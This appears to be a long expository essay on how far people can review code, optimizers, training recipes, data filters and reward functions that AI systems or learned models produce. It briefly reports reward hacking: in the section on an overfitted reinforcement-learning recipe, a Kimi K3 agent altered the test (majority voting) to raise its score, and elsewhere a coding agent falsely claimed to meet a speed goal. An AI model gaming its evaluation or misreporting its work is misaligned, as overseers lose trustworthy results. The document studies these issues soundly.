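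The scheduler in Google's data centres is called Borg. Each job needs a certain amount of processor capacity (CPU) and memory. A machine that has run out of memory but still has idle CPUs can't take more jobs, so its CPUs are stranded. Borg first finds the machines that can run a job and then ranks them, partly by a score. Google had AlphaEvolve improve the scoring function that was already in use. The result, which Novikov and colleagues print in full, amounts to

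score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the job's CPU requirement divided by the machine's free CPU, and m is the same fraction for memory. Other things being equal, the job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 4 CPUs and 16 GB of memory, and three machines have room for it:

| Machine | Free CPUs | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 |
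| B | 5 | 64 GB | 0.80 | 0.25 | −4.56 |
| C | 16 | 64 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.50 |

Machine B ranks last because the job would leave it with one CPU and 48 GB of memory, and most of that memory would probably be stranded. The terms m/c and c/m penalise this imbalance. Their sum is 2 when the job would take equal shares of the free CPU and the free memory, and it grows as the shares move apart. The terms c and m favour machines with plenty of room, so C ranks above A.

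A reader can learn a lot from this formula without running it. It favours the emptiest machine, which is a little surprising because a common rule for packing problems is to fill the fullest machine that still has room. A reviewer might ask why the opposite suits Google's workloads. The code calls c and m "residuals", which means what is left over, but they measure what the job would take. The function also divides by c, so it would fail for a job that requested no CPU, and a reviewer would want to know whether such jobs exist.

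None of this shows whether the rule is good. Google tested that with a simulator that replayed past workloads, then on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and finally by measuring results after introducing the rule in all its data centres. Google reports that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded, but outsiders can't check this figure. By May 2025 the rule had been running for more than a year. A bad scoring function would waste capacity, but it wouldn't send a job to a machine without room for it, because Borg only ranks machines that can already run the job.

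A neural network could replace the formula, reading the same four numbers and returning one score. Deep reinforcement learning would adjust the network's weights so that its scores left fewer resources stranded in simulation. The network's choices would be just as valid, since Borg would still offer it only machines with enough room. Novikov and colleagues considered deep reinforcement learning but say they chose the code because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

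In the worked example, an engineer can explain why machine B lost, calculate the score for a new machine, or weaken one term and know which choices will change. The engineer could also calculate a network's score but would have trouble explaining it, and further training to correct one bad choice might change many others. The rule is also easier to deploy because it is a few lines inside an existing program, with no file of weights to load and keep up to date.

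The claim about performance is harder to assess, because Novikov and colleagues give no figures for the learned alternative. The problem they describe also has only a few inputs, which suits a short formula. A network could take in much more about each job and machine, and in another data centre that might be worth some loss of readability. Still, the comparison shows that a task doesn't need a learned component just because training could produce one. Gemini, which proposed the formula, is a file of weights that nobody can read this way, but a reviewer can judge the formula without knowing how Gemini arrived at it.

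## Optimizers and training recipes

The code for an optimizer or training recipe is as readable as a kernel's and often shorter, but it produces model weights, and there is no known right answer to test them against. A reviewer can check that the code does what its author intended, but someone has to train a model to find out whether the idea is good.

### The AdamW update

AdamW, one of the two optimizers in nanochat, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient g and one of the gradient's square. With common settings, one step is

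m = 0.9 × previous m + 0.1 × g

v = 0.999 × previous v + 0.001 × g²

m′ = m / (1 − 0.9^t) and v′ = v / (1 − 0.999^t)

new weight = old weight − r × m′ / (√v′ + ε) − r × d × old weight

where t is the number of the step, r is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last term, called weight decay, shrinks every weight a little at each step, and d sets by how much. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, and the third line corrects for this.

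A reader can work through the rule by hand. Suppose a weight's first gradient is 0.5. Then m′ and √v′ are both 0.5, so, leaving out the decay, the weight goes down by exactly r. A first gradient of 0.005 would move the weight by the same amount, whereas under plain gradient descent the move would be a hundred times smaller. Now suppose the second gradient is −0.1, which on its own would push the weight up. Then m′ = 0.184 and √v′ = 0.360, so the weight goes down by another 0.51r, because m′ still includes the first gradient.

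A reviewer who knows the formula can catch mistakes in the code. For example, a programmer might add the decay term d × old weight to g at the top instead of subtracting it at the end. The decay would then be divided by √v′, so weights with large gradients would shrink less than the others. The model would still train, perhaps a little worse, so people might not notice the mistake from the results. An automatic test can also find it by comparing one step on a few made-up numbers with a trusted implementation, as testers do for kernels.

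The reviewer can't tell from any of this whether 0.9 is better than 0.95, or whether to use AdamW at all. Those questions take experiments, which can be a lot of work. *OmniOpt* (Li et al., 2026), which surveys and benchmarks modern optimizers, has 12 authors and runs to 91 pages. Experimental results can also be ambiguous, because a model's score depends on the combination of network, data and optimizer. *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang et al., 2026) discusses what to conclude when a new kind of network trains poorly with the usual optimizers. The network may be worse, or nobody may have found the optimizer that suits it.

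Muon, nanochat's other optimizer, works on a whole grid of weights at once. It keeps a running average of the gradient grid, which typically pushes hard in a few directions and weakly in the rest, and evens out the strengths before changing the weights. The simplest way to do this is to scale the grid X so that no strength exceeds 1 and then repeat

X ← 1.5 X − 0.5 X Xᵀ X

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. Each step turns a strength s into 1.5s − 0.5s³, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 1.00. A reviewer can test this without training anything. But the version in common use runs a faster formula that leaves the strengths anywhere between about 0.5 and 1.5, because in experiments this did the models no harm. As with a kernel's tolerance, the acceptable error comes from experience with finished models.

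### Update rules that are neural networks

An update rule can be a neural network instead of a formula. This network, called a learned optimizer, takes gradients and other statistics from a training run and outputs the changes to the model's weights or the size of the next step. Its developers train it on many small problems, adjusting the optimizer's own weights until the runs it controls produce good results.

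*POP* (2026) describes a learned optimizer that chooses step sizes after training on millions of artificial functions. On 47 benchmark functions, it ranked above the classical optimizers and a recent learned one under the same budget. *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (2024) describes a learned optimizer for reinforcement learning, trained only to maximize the final reward of the agents it updates. It generalized to unfamiliar game environments better than Adam, the predecessor of AdamW.

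In these systems, people can read the programs that train and run the network, but the rule is in the weights. A reviewer couldn't repeat the check for misplaced weight decay, because there is no formula to compare the network with.

A rule can also combine a formula with a neural network. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) present a Sakana AI system in which coding agents propose ideas, run experiments and write up the results. The researchers asked the system to design a learned evolution strategy, a kind of optimizer that needs no gradients. An evolution strategy samples candidate solutions around a centre, scores them, moves the centre towards the better ones and adjusts how widely it samples next. CMA-ES is the standard hand-written method.

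The version that Claude Opus 5 developed draws each candidate as

candidate = m + σ × d × z

where m is the centre, σ the overall step size, d a separate spread for each number in the solution, and z random noise. This is a simplified, hand-written form of CMA-ES. The agent added three small networks with 364 learned numbers in total. One adjusts how much each candidate counts towards the new centre, another adjusts how far the centre and the step size move, and the last adjusts how fast the spreads adapt. The code limits every adjustment to a factor between ½ and 2.

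A reader can learn a fair amount about this rule before running it. If the networks output zeros, every factor is 1 and the update equations are the hand-written ones. If the hand-written rule would move the centre by 0.1, the network can change that to anything from 0.05 to 0.2. This limit applies only to a single round, so small pushes in one direction can add up over 2,000 rounds.

The code also contains a fixed mechanism, written by the agent, that can never switch on during the 50-round runs that trained the networks. It can only matter in longer runs, like those on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose score guided the agent's search. Lange and colleagues take this as a sign that the validation task influenced the design. A reader could suspect this by comparing two numbers in the program, but not by looking at the 364 learned numbers.

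After the search, the researchers tested the finished rule on eight simulated control tasks with 16 new random seeds each. Its average final result matched or beat CMA-ES on six tasks, including five of the seven that the agent had not used in its search, and fell short on HalfCheetah and Hopper. These tests evolved simple controllers for simulated robots, so they don't show that such a rule would help train a language model.

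DiscoRL, which Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, puts much more of the rule in a neural network. While nanochat uses a written formula to turn the grader's scores into changes to the weights, DiscoRL uses a network that takes an agent's actions, predictions and rewards and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. The researchers trained this network on the experience of a large population of agents in many game environments. The resulting rule beat all existing ones on Atari games, a standard benchmark, and outperformed several leading methods on benchmarks not used in its training.

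That makes it hard to argue that people should always prefer a formula, as Google did for its scheduler. But the researchers had to run experiments to find out what DiscoRL's rule does, for example by watching when the agents' learned predictions rose and fell. A reviewer has to rely on the training program, the test results and the code around the network.

### One editable file and a five-minute limit

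A training recipe specifies the optimizer, architecture, loss, data order and schedule. Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, lets a coding agent change nearly all of these. *Applying an Agentic Coding Tool for Improving Published Algorithm Implementations* (Suwannik, 2026) describes autoresearch's design as one bootstrap file, one file that the agent may write to, and a prompt.

The agent can edit train.py, which contains the network, the optimizer and the training loop. It must not edit the other file, prepare.py, which prepares the text and computes the score, so it cannot improve its result by making the evaluation easier.

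The summary *AI Agents Auto-Optimize Nanochat LLM Training on One GPU* describes experiments that each train a model for five minutes and score it by its loss on held-out text, in bits per byte. Dividing by bytes keeps scores comparable if the agent changes the list of tokens. A loss of 3.2 bits per four-byte token gives a score of 0.8, as does a loss of 1.6 bits per two-byte token. The time limit makes speed matter too, since faster code gets through more text. It also makes results depend on the machine, so a change that helps on one chip may not help on another.

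Karpathy had spent months tuning his GPT-2 setup by hand before he left an agent to work on it overnight. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, the agent found small adjustments he had overlooked, some of which interact. A reviewer can easily see that a number has changed, but when changes interact, nobody can judge them one at a time, so the reviewer has to rely on measured results.

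Scores vary a little by chance, and the agent keeps whatever scores better, so it can keep useless changes. Suppose one useless change in 20 looks like an improvement by luck. At five minutes each, an agent can run about 90 experiments in a night, so four or five useless changes might get into the script. They would look as sensible as the other changes. Repeating the promising runs with new random seeds removes most of the useless changes but takes more computing.

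Karpathy concluded that researchers should take themselves out of the loop wherever an objective score exists. He doesn't expect the same success elsewhere, saying that "anything that feels softer is, like, worse".

### Three recipes and their specialist agents

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of this loop in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*. They gave each agent a specialty, such as architecture, data, schedule or systems. Each agent read the record of earlier trials, wrote down a hypothesis, edited the code and submitted it. A separate program measured each result and added it to the record, including the reason for any failure. No human chose proposals or repaired code once a run had started.

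The agents worked on three tasks. The goal of Parameter Golf is to produce the best language model whose code and weights fit in 16 megabytes, after ten minutes of training on eight GPUs. The nanochat task uses a 12-layer version of Karpathy's model, scored on CORE, a collection of language tests. The last task is to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, as quickly as possible.

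| Task | Score | Start | Best | Change | Trials | Improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Bits per byte (lower is better) | 1.0810 | 1.0722 | −0.81% | 900 | 36 |
| nanochat, 12 layers | CORE (higher is better) | 0.1618 | 0.2244 | +38.7% | 200 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Seconds of training | 26.36 | 25.15 | −4.59% | 97 | 4 |

Of the 1,197 trials, 45 improved on the best score so far, 592 ran properly without improving it, and 560 crashed, exceeded a limit or missed the required accuracy. A reviewer who read only the final recipes would miss these results, including the failures, which help explain why the code looks as it does.

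In a comparison on Parameter Golf, agents that could read the record found 16 improvements in 200 trials, while agents that saw only the current best score found three. Without the record, 61.5% of trials exceeded the evaluation time limit, compared with 19.0% with it.

The large gain on nanochat began with a switch to a faster attention kernel. In the starting recipe, most layers attended to only a short stretch of preceding text, and one in four attended to all of it. An agent noticed that the restricted layers used a slow kernel on the researchers' machines. It changed all 12 layers to attend to the whole text, which let them use a fast kernel, so the network covered more text in less time. Later trials used the time saved for more training, raising the target ratio for training text from 12 to 100 and eventually to 130. The increase to 100 brought the largest single jump, 0.0334 of the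 total gain of 0.0626.

A reviewer could check the kernel change as the previous section described. The ratio change edits a single number. Anyone in the field would expect more text to help, but nobody could have predicted 0.0334 from the code. The comparison also makes the agents look slightly better than they are, because nanochat's training length is set by the size of the model, and Karpathy didn't write it to fill this contest's time limit.

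The image classifier shows both kinds of edit in one recipe. One agent removed most of the accuracy checks that the script ran only for logging, and a reader can confirm that this saves time without changing the trained network. Other agents shortened the training and raised the learning rate, and one version finished in 25.17 seconds but fell just short of 96% accuracy. The next successful edit shortened the warmup, the period at the start when the learning rate climbs to its full value, and brought accuracy back above 96% in 25.15 seconds. A reviewer can tell from the warmup edit what the learning rate will be at each step, but only the ten or so training runs behind each measurement could show that accuracy would recover.

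Ning and colleagues found that the agents combined and repaired known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the original Transformer, the design behind today's language models. This makes the recipes easier to review, since a reader can look up most of the parts. The researchers also kept the scoring program out of the agents' reach. Results are harder to interpret when an agent also writes the test. In NVIDIA's *How to Run an Autoresearch Workflow with RL Agent Skills*, Codex built a visual counting task from scratch and trained a small model on it, raising the model's accuracy from 25.0% to 96.9%. Someone has to review the task as well as the recipe to know what that figure means.

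### A reinforcement-learning recipe that overfitted

Lange and colleagues also used their system on a reinforcement-learning recipe that trains a small maths model on competition problems, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent. Across 50 rounds of ideas, the best score rose from about 52.7% to 71.9% on the problems that guided the search. On test problems that the agent never saw, the initial recipe scored 47.8% and the best recipes scored up to 68.0%.

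The gain mostly held up, but some of the agent's settings were so aggressive that training occasionally collapsed when the researchers ran the recipe again. They suspect that the search had overfitted these settings to the validation problems. Codex's rules for recognising verses were also overfitted, but in this recipe the overfitted part was a few ordinary-looking numbers.

A reviewer can reason about some of the agent's other changes without training a model. The starting recipe divides each answer's share of the loss by the answer's length, so each token in a long correct answer has less effect on the model than each token in a short one. A correct answer that scores 0.75 above average, as in the nanochat example, gives each token a weight of 0.0075 if it is 100 tokens long and 0.00075 if it is 1,000 tokens long. The agent replaced the length with a fixed constant, a fix it could have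 found in recent papers. A reviewer can see from the formula that this removes the bias, but not whether it will raise accuracy.

The researchers also let other models run the same search. In two of the three runs with Kimi K3, the agent changed how the script tested the model, for example by letting it answer each problem several times and taking a majority vote. This raised the score without improving the training. The researchers had asked for better training but hadn't told the agent to keep the test the same, and none of the automatic checks caught the change. Lange and colleagues found it when they read the programs. Reading was more useful here than it usually is for a recipe, because they could check the code against a clear purpose.

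### Recipes that change during the run

In all of these searches, an agent edits the recipe between runs. Each version is a finished program before training starts, so a person could read it first and run the old and new versions side by side. Two reports from autumn 2026 describe agents that edit the recipe while the model trains.

Bai and colleagues let an agent rewrite only the optimizer. Their system, OPAL, watches the training run and writes new source code for the update rule in response to what it observes, such as a sudden jump in the loss. They had in mind a student with a new dataset, one GPU and a single day, who can't try many recipes. The agent in the reported runs was Claude Opus 5.5.

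On a dataset of Amharic text, the standard recipe ended at 83.48 bits per sentence on held-out text, where lower is better. OPAL started from that recipe and reached 81.11 in one run. Trying many learning rates for the standard recipe gave 80.89, and starting OPAL from that improved recipe gave 80.73. The learning-rate search alone therefore achieved most of the improvement, and OPAL's advantage was achieving most of it in a single run. On image generation, where people seldom tune the optimizer, OPAL improved one model's standard quality score from 2.18 to 1.83, where lower is also better.

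Each version of OPAL's optimizer is ordinary code that a reader can follow as easily as AdamW. But the agent writes each version for one point in one run and uses it immediately, so it has already changed the weights by the time anyone reads it.

doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) goes much further. The agent examines the network's internal state during training, looks for things that the network fails to learn, and responds by changing the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture. Its most unusual edits are "code layers", small programs that the agent writes and inserts into the network between the ordinary layers. Gradient descent continues to train everything around them and also sets how much the network relies on each one.

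The main experiment used CLRS-Text, a collection of classical algorithms written out as text. A model trained in the usual way handled problems of the sizes it had seen but failed at the sizes in between, even after twice as much training. With code layers, accuracy at the in-between sizes rose from 33% to 79%. In another experiment, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted as the agent on itself, and its accuracy on two mathematics competitions rose from 64% to 71%. These competitions are short, so this gain may reflect only a handful of problems. The company reported all these figures itself and calls them early signs.

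doubleAI argues that code layers help because a program applies the same rule to every input, seen or unseen, and so generalises by construction. This is too strong. Codex's table of verse numbers was also a program, and it applied its rule faithfully to every input while being useless for nearly all of them. A program generalises if its author has found a general rule, which is what a reviewer would have to judge.

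Code layers are hard to judge in that way. Their arithmetic has a fixed meaning, but they take in the network's internal numbers, which come from weights that nobody wrote. One layer calculates how the network's internal representations should change and corrects them while the model produces its answer. A reader can follow each operation and still not know what the corrected numbers represent. The company itself says the layers are often "alien".

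doubleAI also found that layers the agent added during training gave different results from the same layers put in place from the start. The final architecture is therefore not enough to reproduce the model. The recipe consists of the changes the agent made, the step at which it made each one, and the state the network had reached by then.

Such a record can be complete and legible, but reviewers get it after the changes have taken effect. Before the run, they can read only the starting code, the limits on what the agent may change, the test whose score it has to improve and its instructions, which are usually in English. To read each change before it takes effect, people would have to pause the run, possibly many times, and leave the chips idle.

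They could also review the finished record, turn it into an ordinary program that makes each change at the recorded step, and train the model again from the start. The second run would follow a recipe that someone had read beforehand. But it would use as much computing as the first and produce somewhat different weights, so someone would have to test the new model as well.

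## Data pipelines and reward functions

A training recipe specifies how to update a model's weights at each step, and the data and the grader determine what the model learns to do. The programs that prepare data and compute rewards are mostly short and easy to read. But many of them call a trained network to make decisions, and a reviewer can learn little about those decisions by reading the program.

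### A web page's route into Olmo 3

Few developers publish enough for outsiders to trace a page through the whole process. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) notes that open-weight releases often leave out the exact data mixture, the filtering programs and the rejected sources. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a corpus of 8.2 trillion tokens, including model-written text, that was processed with written rules and trained filters. It leaves most of the details to an earlier report.

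The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published much more about its Olmo 3 models, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 built the training data, called Dolma 3. A web page that teaches people to solve quadratic equations, for example, would start as one of 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web.

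Written rules first drop pages with blocklisted addresses. They also drop pages that are too short or too long, have too many symbols or too few letters, repeat the same text, or contain common spam phrases. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists one widely used set of thresholds, which includes 50 to 100,000 words per page, an average word length of 3 to 10 characters, and at least two of eight common words such as "the" and "that". A 600-word lesson on quadratic equations passes these tests, but a list of 600 part numbers fails the last one.

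A reader can tell from a rule whether it will remove a given page, but not how many pages it will remove in total. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites full of machine-generated text, reuses the rules from an earlier version of Dolma with some changes. It drops a rule that rejected pages when cleaning removed over half their lines, because the rule threw out many valid pages with a lot of menus and other boilerplate. It drops another because it removed only 0.003% of characters. Descriptions in papers can also be vaguer than code. For example, the survey mentions a published rule that deletes lines "mainly" in capitals, without a threshold.

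A small trained classifier then removes pages that aren't in English. Together, the rules and the classifier cut the collection by 84.6%. Ettinger and colleagues give no separate figure for the classifier, but it presumably accounts for a lot of the reduction, since much of the web is in other languages.

Removing duplicates takes three programs. The first computes a fingerprint of each page's text and deletes exact copies. The second finds near-copies by comparing short sequences of words. If two versions of a page contain 1,000 distinct sequences each and share 900, they have 1,100 between them, so their similarity is 900/1,100, or 82%, and the program would probably keep only the more recently crawled version. The third deletes passages of 500 bytes or more that also occur elsewhere, such as a site's standard footer, and keeps at least one copy of each.

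Two more trained classifiers assign each remaining page a topic and a quality score. A program sorts the pages in each of the 24 topics into 20 tiers by score, then sets how often each tier appears in the training data. In the example that Ettinger and colleagues plot, the program drops the bottom 40% of pages and includes the top 5% seven times.

| Step | Written or learned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
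| Rules and language filter | Written rules, learned language filter | 252.6 billion pages | About 38.7 billion pages |
| Exact copies | Written | 38.7 billion pages | 12.8 billion pages |
| Near-copies | Written | 12.8 billion pages | 9.8 billion pages |
| Repeated passages | Written | About 9.5 trillion tokens | 8.14 trillion tokens |
| Topic and quality scores | Learned | 8.14 trillion tokens | The same tokens in 480 groups |
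| Selection and repetition | Written program using learned scores | 8.14 trillion tokens, 9.67 billion pages | 4.51 trillion tokens, 3.15 billion pages |

The 9.5 trillion figure is an estimate based on the 14% of text that the step removed. The last row counts each repeated page once but counts its tokens every time the page appears.

To choose the share of each topic, Ai2 trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted formulas that predict test results from the mixture, and used them to search for the best mixture. Only experiments can justify these shares, as with the learning rates in a recipe.

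Academic papers, code, maths pages and Wikipedia bring the final mix to 5.93 trillion tokens. Ai2 also publishes *Dolma 3 Pool*, the larger collection it selected from, and warns in the description that this is not the data the models were trained on. A reviewer who downloaded the pool by mistake would be reading billions of pages that were not used in training.

### What scores 3 or above

The maths pages come from FineMath, a collection of educational web pages with a trained classifier that scores them out of 4. Ai2 kept pages that scored 3 or above, which takes a filter like this:

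```
model = load_weights("maths_quality.bin")
for page in pages:
    if model.score(page) >= 3:
        keep(page)
```

A reviewer can confirm in a minute that the filter keeps every page scoring at least 3, but can't tell from these lines which pages score that high. If someone had trained the classifier with the good and bad examples swapped, the program would be identical, but it would keep the worst pages. The filter's effect is large. The pages that passed contain 34.1 billion tokens, which Ai2 repeated to fill 152 billion.

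The best clue to what a score measures is the classifier's training data. Ai2 took the good examples for its general quality classifier from three collections of chatbot conversations or instructions with answers, and one of simple explanations that Reddit users wrote for one another. The bad examples were 30 gigabytes of ordinary web text that had already passed simpler filters. A high score therefore means that a page looks more like a chatbot's answer or a simple explanation than like typical web text, so a good poem could easily score badly. Favoring such pages may be just what an assistant needs, but readers would be unlikely to guess that preference from a variable called "quality".

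A reviewer can partly read the classifier itself. It uses fastText, a simple method that in effect gives each word and short phrase one learned number and averages them over the page. If "solve" counts +0.8, "step" +0.5 and "subscribe" −1.1, a page with just those words averages 0.07, which gives it a 52% chance of being a good page. A reviewer could list the words that raise the score most and check whether they look sensible. However, a fastText model can have millions of these numbers, and larger networks can't be broken down word by word like this.

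Learned filters noticeably affect the trained model. *DataComp-LM*, a project that compares ways of selecting training text from a 240-trillion-token web collection, found that model-based filtering was key to a good training set. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) compared small models trained on the output of different pipelines. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing earns 25%, the model trained with the paper's own pipeline scored 32.14%, compared with 31.98% for DataComp-LM's pipeline and 29.88% for FineWeb's.

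An important filter may also be in someone else's code. *EngGPT2* (2026) combined public datasets and relied on their original creators for quality scores, deduplication and most other cleaning. A reviewer of the EngGPT2 pipeline would find a copyright filter but not the classifiers that had already selected the text.

### Text written by other models

The lesson on quadratic equations might also reach Olmo 3 by another route. If FineMath's classifier gave it a 4, Ai2 sent it to Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a prompt to rewrite it. Ai2 used the rewritten pages, which total 5.6 billion tokens, in a 100-billion-token training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Ai2 labels about 57.5 billion of that stage's tokens as synthetic. Language models wrote most of these, and some come from templates.

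The program that does the rewriting is a short loop around an English prompt and Qwen3's weights. Nobody can tell from these which pages will contain mistakes, so a reviewer has to compare each rewritten page with its original. For some synthetic data, a written program can check the results instead. Ai2 used a program to generate one set of problems, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini solve them, and kept only the solutions that a Python checker accepted. A correct checker rejects every wrong final answer, but it can accept a solution whose bad reasoning happens to reach the right one.

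To test a new dataset, Ai2 continued training a model on a mixture of that dataset and web text, usually 5 billion tokens of each, and compared the result with training on web text alone. It tested five kinds of model-written text from Nvidia's Nemotron collection this way. Question-and-answer pairs helped, and the other four did worse than natural text.

In another test, Ai2 included in the data the special markers that separate the turns of a chat, and the score on grade-school maths problems fell from 49.43 to 0. The model had started writing the markers into its answers, which caused errors in the program that extracts them. When Ai2 used ordinary text instead of the markers, the score was 46.02. A person reading the data would probably not have objected to the markers.

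Some developers have gone further and trained only on synthetic text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that grew out of 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The French company PleIAs and its academic partners used a leading model's outputs to train two smaller models, which then wrote most of the corpus, and measured its quality with another trained model. A network with about 600 million weights trained on SYNTH scored 16 to 17 points higher on multiple-choice tests than two identical networks, one trained on Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs, even though those two were also fine-tuned. The approach seems to work, at least for small models. But a reviewer who wants to know where a sentence in SYNTH came from has to trace it back through two generations of models, and a model can pass on traits through text that looks harmless.

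### How long it would take to read

A reviewer of the pretraining data could read the pipeline code, inspect the classifier, or read the data. Suppose the code is as long as all of nanochat, about 8,700 lines, and the reviewer reads 200 lines an hour. Reading the code would then take about 44 hours, a little over a working week.

Reading the classifier's numbers in order isn't useful. Its bad examples alone contain about 5 billion words, which would take one person more than 170 years to read at 240 words a minute and 2,000 hours a year.

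For the data, a rule of thumb of 0.75 words per token gives

5.93 trillion tokens × 0.75 = 4.4 trillion words

4.4 trillion words / 240 per minute = 18.5 billion minutes

which is about 154,000 working years. Skipping the repeated pages would still leave something like 95,000. SYNTH is unusual here, because its source articles come to only about 80 million tokens, which one person could read in two years. The corpus that models made from them would take about 2,000.

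Good records help people choose what to read. The developers of the German and English model count the tokens they took from each source. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma et al., 2026) describes a tool that records every decision about every sample, with a reason for each rejection. Such a record could show that the lesson scored 2.7 when the threshold was 3, but the reviewer would still have to find out why it got that score.

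### Unit tests, reward models and rubric judges

Olmo 3's reinforcement learning uses several graders. The maths grader works like nanochat's, but uses an algebra library so that ½ and 0.5 count as equal. For coding, a program runs the model's code against test cases. For instructions with definite requirements, such as a word limit, functions check each requirement. These programs score about 80% of the 104,869 prompts for the reasoning version of the model. The rest are general chat prompts, and a language model, Qwen3 32B, scores the answers between 0 and 1, sometimes using a reference answer. Other developers use a reward model for this.

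| | Unit tests | Reward model | Language model with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The tests and the program that runs them | The programs that train and run the network | The program that sends the answer to the judge and reads the score |
| Text | The task description | Instructions to the people who compared answers, and the answers they compared | The rubric, a written list of what earns points |
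| Learned | Nothing, unless a model wrote the tests | The score | How well the answer meets the rubric |
| How people notice a fault | Reading the tests, or running a solution they know is wrong | Comparing scores with new human choices, and looking for odd patterns in the top answers | Comparing scores with a person's, or with a second judge's |

Suppose a task asks for a program that sorts a list, and none of the test lists contains a repeated number. A program that sorts the list but also deletes duplicates would pass. A reviewer who reads the tests can notice the missing case and add a test with a repeated number.

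Tests are harder to review when models write them. For about half of Olmo 3's coding prompts, Ai2 had models rewrite the problem, write a solution and write tests. A program then ran the tests on the solution, kept the example if more than 80% passed, and deleted the failing tests. This removes many bad tests, but it can also remove good ones. If a solution has a bug but still passes more than 80% of its tests, the program deletes the tests that reveal the bug, and the remaining tests accept it. A reviewer can see this risk by reading the procedure, but would have to check the tests and solutions to find out how often it happened.

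In the usual kind of reward model, if answer A scores a and answer B scores b, the predicted chance that people prefer A is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

so scores of 2 and 1 mean a 73% chance. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit people's choices. If the people who compared answers tended to like long ones, long answers get higher scores, and reinforcement learning then makes the model wordier. No line of the program mentions length. Somebody would have to notice the longer answers and suspect the grader.

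People can debate the standard in a rubric before anyone uses it. A rubric for medical questions might give one point for stating the dose and another for saying when to see a doctor. If it has no point for asking about allergies, a doctor could notice that by reading it. But whether a vague remark about doctors earns the point depends on the judge model's weights. The judge can also score only what the program shows it. For open-ended chat, Ai2 prompts its judge to score the answer's general quality, which leaves a reviewer little to read. Judges can also be too generous, like the one that accepted a coding agent's claim to have met its speed goal for an attention kernel.

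### Reward functions written by language models

A language model can also write the grader as a program. The best-known early example is Eureka, a 2023 system from Nvidia and several universities that trains simulated robots. It gave GPT-4 the simulator's source code and a task description, and GPT-4 wrote several reward functions in Python. Eureka trained a robot controller with each one, sent GPT-4 a summary of the results, and asked for better versions. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka's rewards reached the level of human experts in 83% of 29 simulated environments, but the method needs many full training runs.

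*Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) claims that a reward function written as code is transparent and that a human can inspect and debug it. For example, suppose a robot arm has 200 time steps to lift a cup. At every step it gets between 0 and 1 for being close to the cup, and lifting the cup adds 100 and ends the attempt. An arm that hovers near the cup and gets 0.9 at every step scores 180. An arm that lifts the cup after 40 steps, averaging 0.8 on the way, scores 32 + 100 = 132. A reader can work out on paper that hovering scores higher, and fix this by raising the bonus to 200.

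So the claim holds for the reward function but not for the controller, which is a trained network. As *Weights or Skills?* (2026) puts it, "what ships is still weights". The corrected reward makes lifting the cup worthwhile, but a reader can't tell from it whether the arm will learn to lift the cup gently or spill the coffee.

Later systems are better at finding such faults automatically. Eureka's summary contains only statistics, such as the average of each part of the reward, so the language model has to infer that the arm is hovering. *RDA* (2026) describes a system that also analyzes the robot's recorded movements to find what went wrong. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (October 2026) reported a smaller version of Eureka's search, in which GPT-6 Astra wrote two reward functions in each of two rounds, so a person could easily read all four.

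People still have to define success. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) notes that Eureka improves reward functions but can't define good performance by itself. A reviewer can therefore check the reward function against the human definition.

### The least reviewable part that decides the output

These cases suggest that a program is only as reviewable as the least reviewable part that determines its output. In the four-line maths filter, that part is the classifier. In a Eureka reward function, no learned part determines the reward, so the whole function is reviewable even though GPT-4 wrote it. If the same function called GPT-4 at each step to rate the robot's performance, it would be no more reviewable than a rubric judge.

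*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) shows how much a pipeline's results can depend on the model it calls. Its hand-designed pipeline asks a language model to write a Python program that plays Cleanup, a game in which ten players pick apples and have to keep a river clean so that the apples grow. The same pipeline reached an average score of 1.93 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.86 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A reviewer could have read the whole pipeline without learning that the choice of model would more than double the score.

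One objection is that a learned part may hardly matter to the result, and Gallego's other experiments partly support this. He let a coding agent rewrite the prompts, the feedback and the helper functions, and with the improved pipelines both models scored between 3.1 and 3.2. Code can also limit a learned part, as in the evolution strategy whose networks could change each update by at most a factor of two. The principle allows for this, because such a part decides the output only within its limit, which a reviewer can check.

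One way to test whether a part matters is to replace its scores with random ones and repeat the run. In Olmo 3's web data, the final selection dropped two thirds of the pages, so the topic and quality scores clearly matter. Whether an effect is small also depends on what people care about. Ai2 used two small language models and some written rules to filter its academic PDFs for private information, which removed only 4.9% of the PDFs. The filter hardly affects the model's ability at maths, but it matters a great deal to a person whose bank statement got through.

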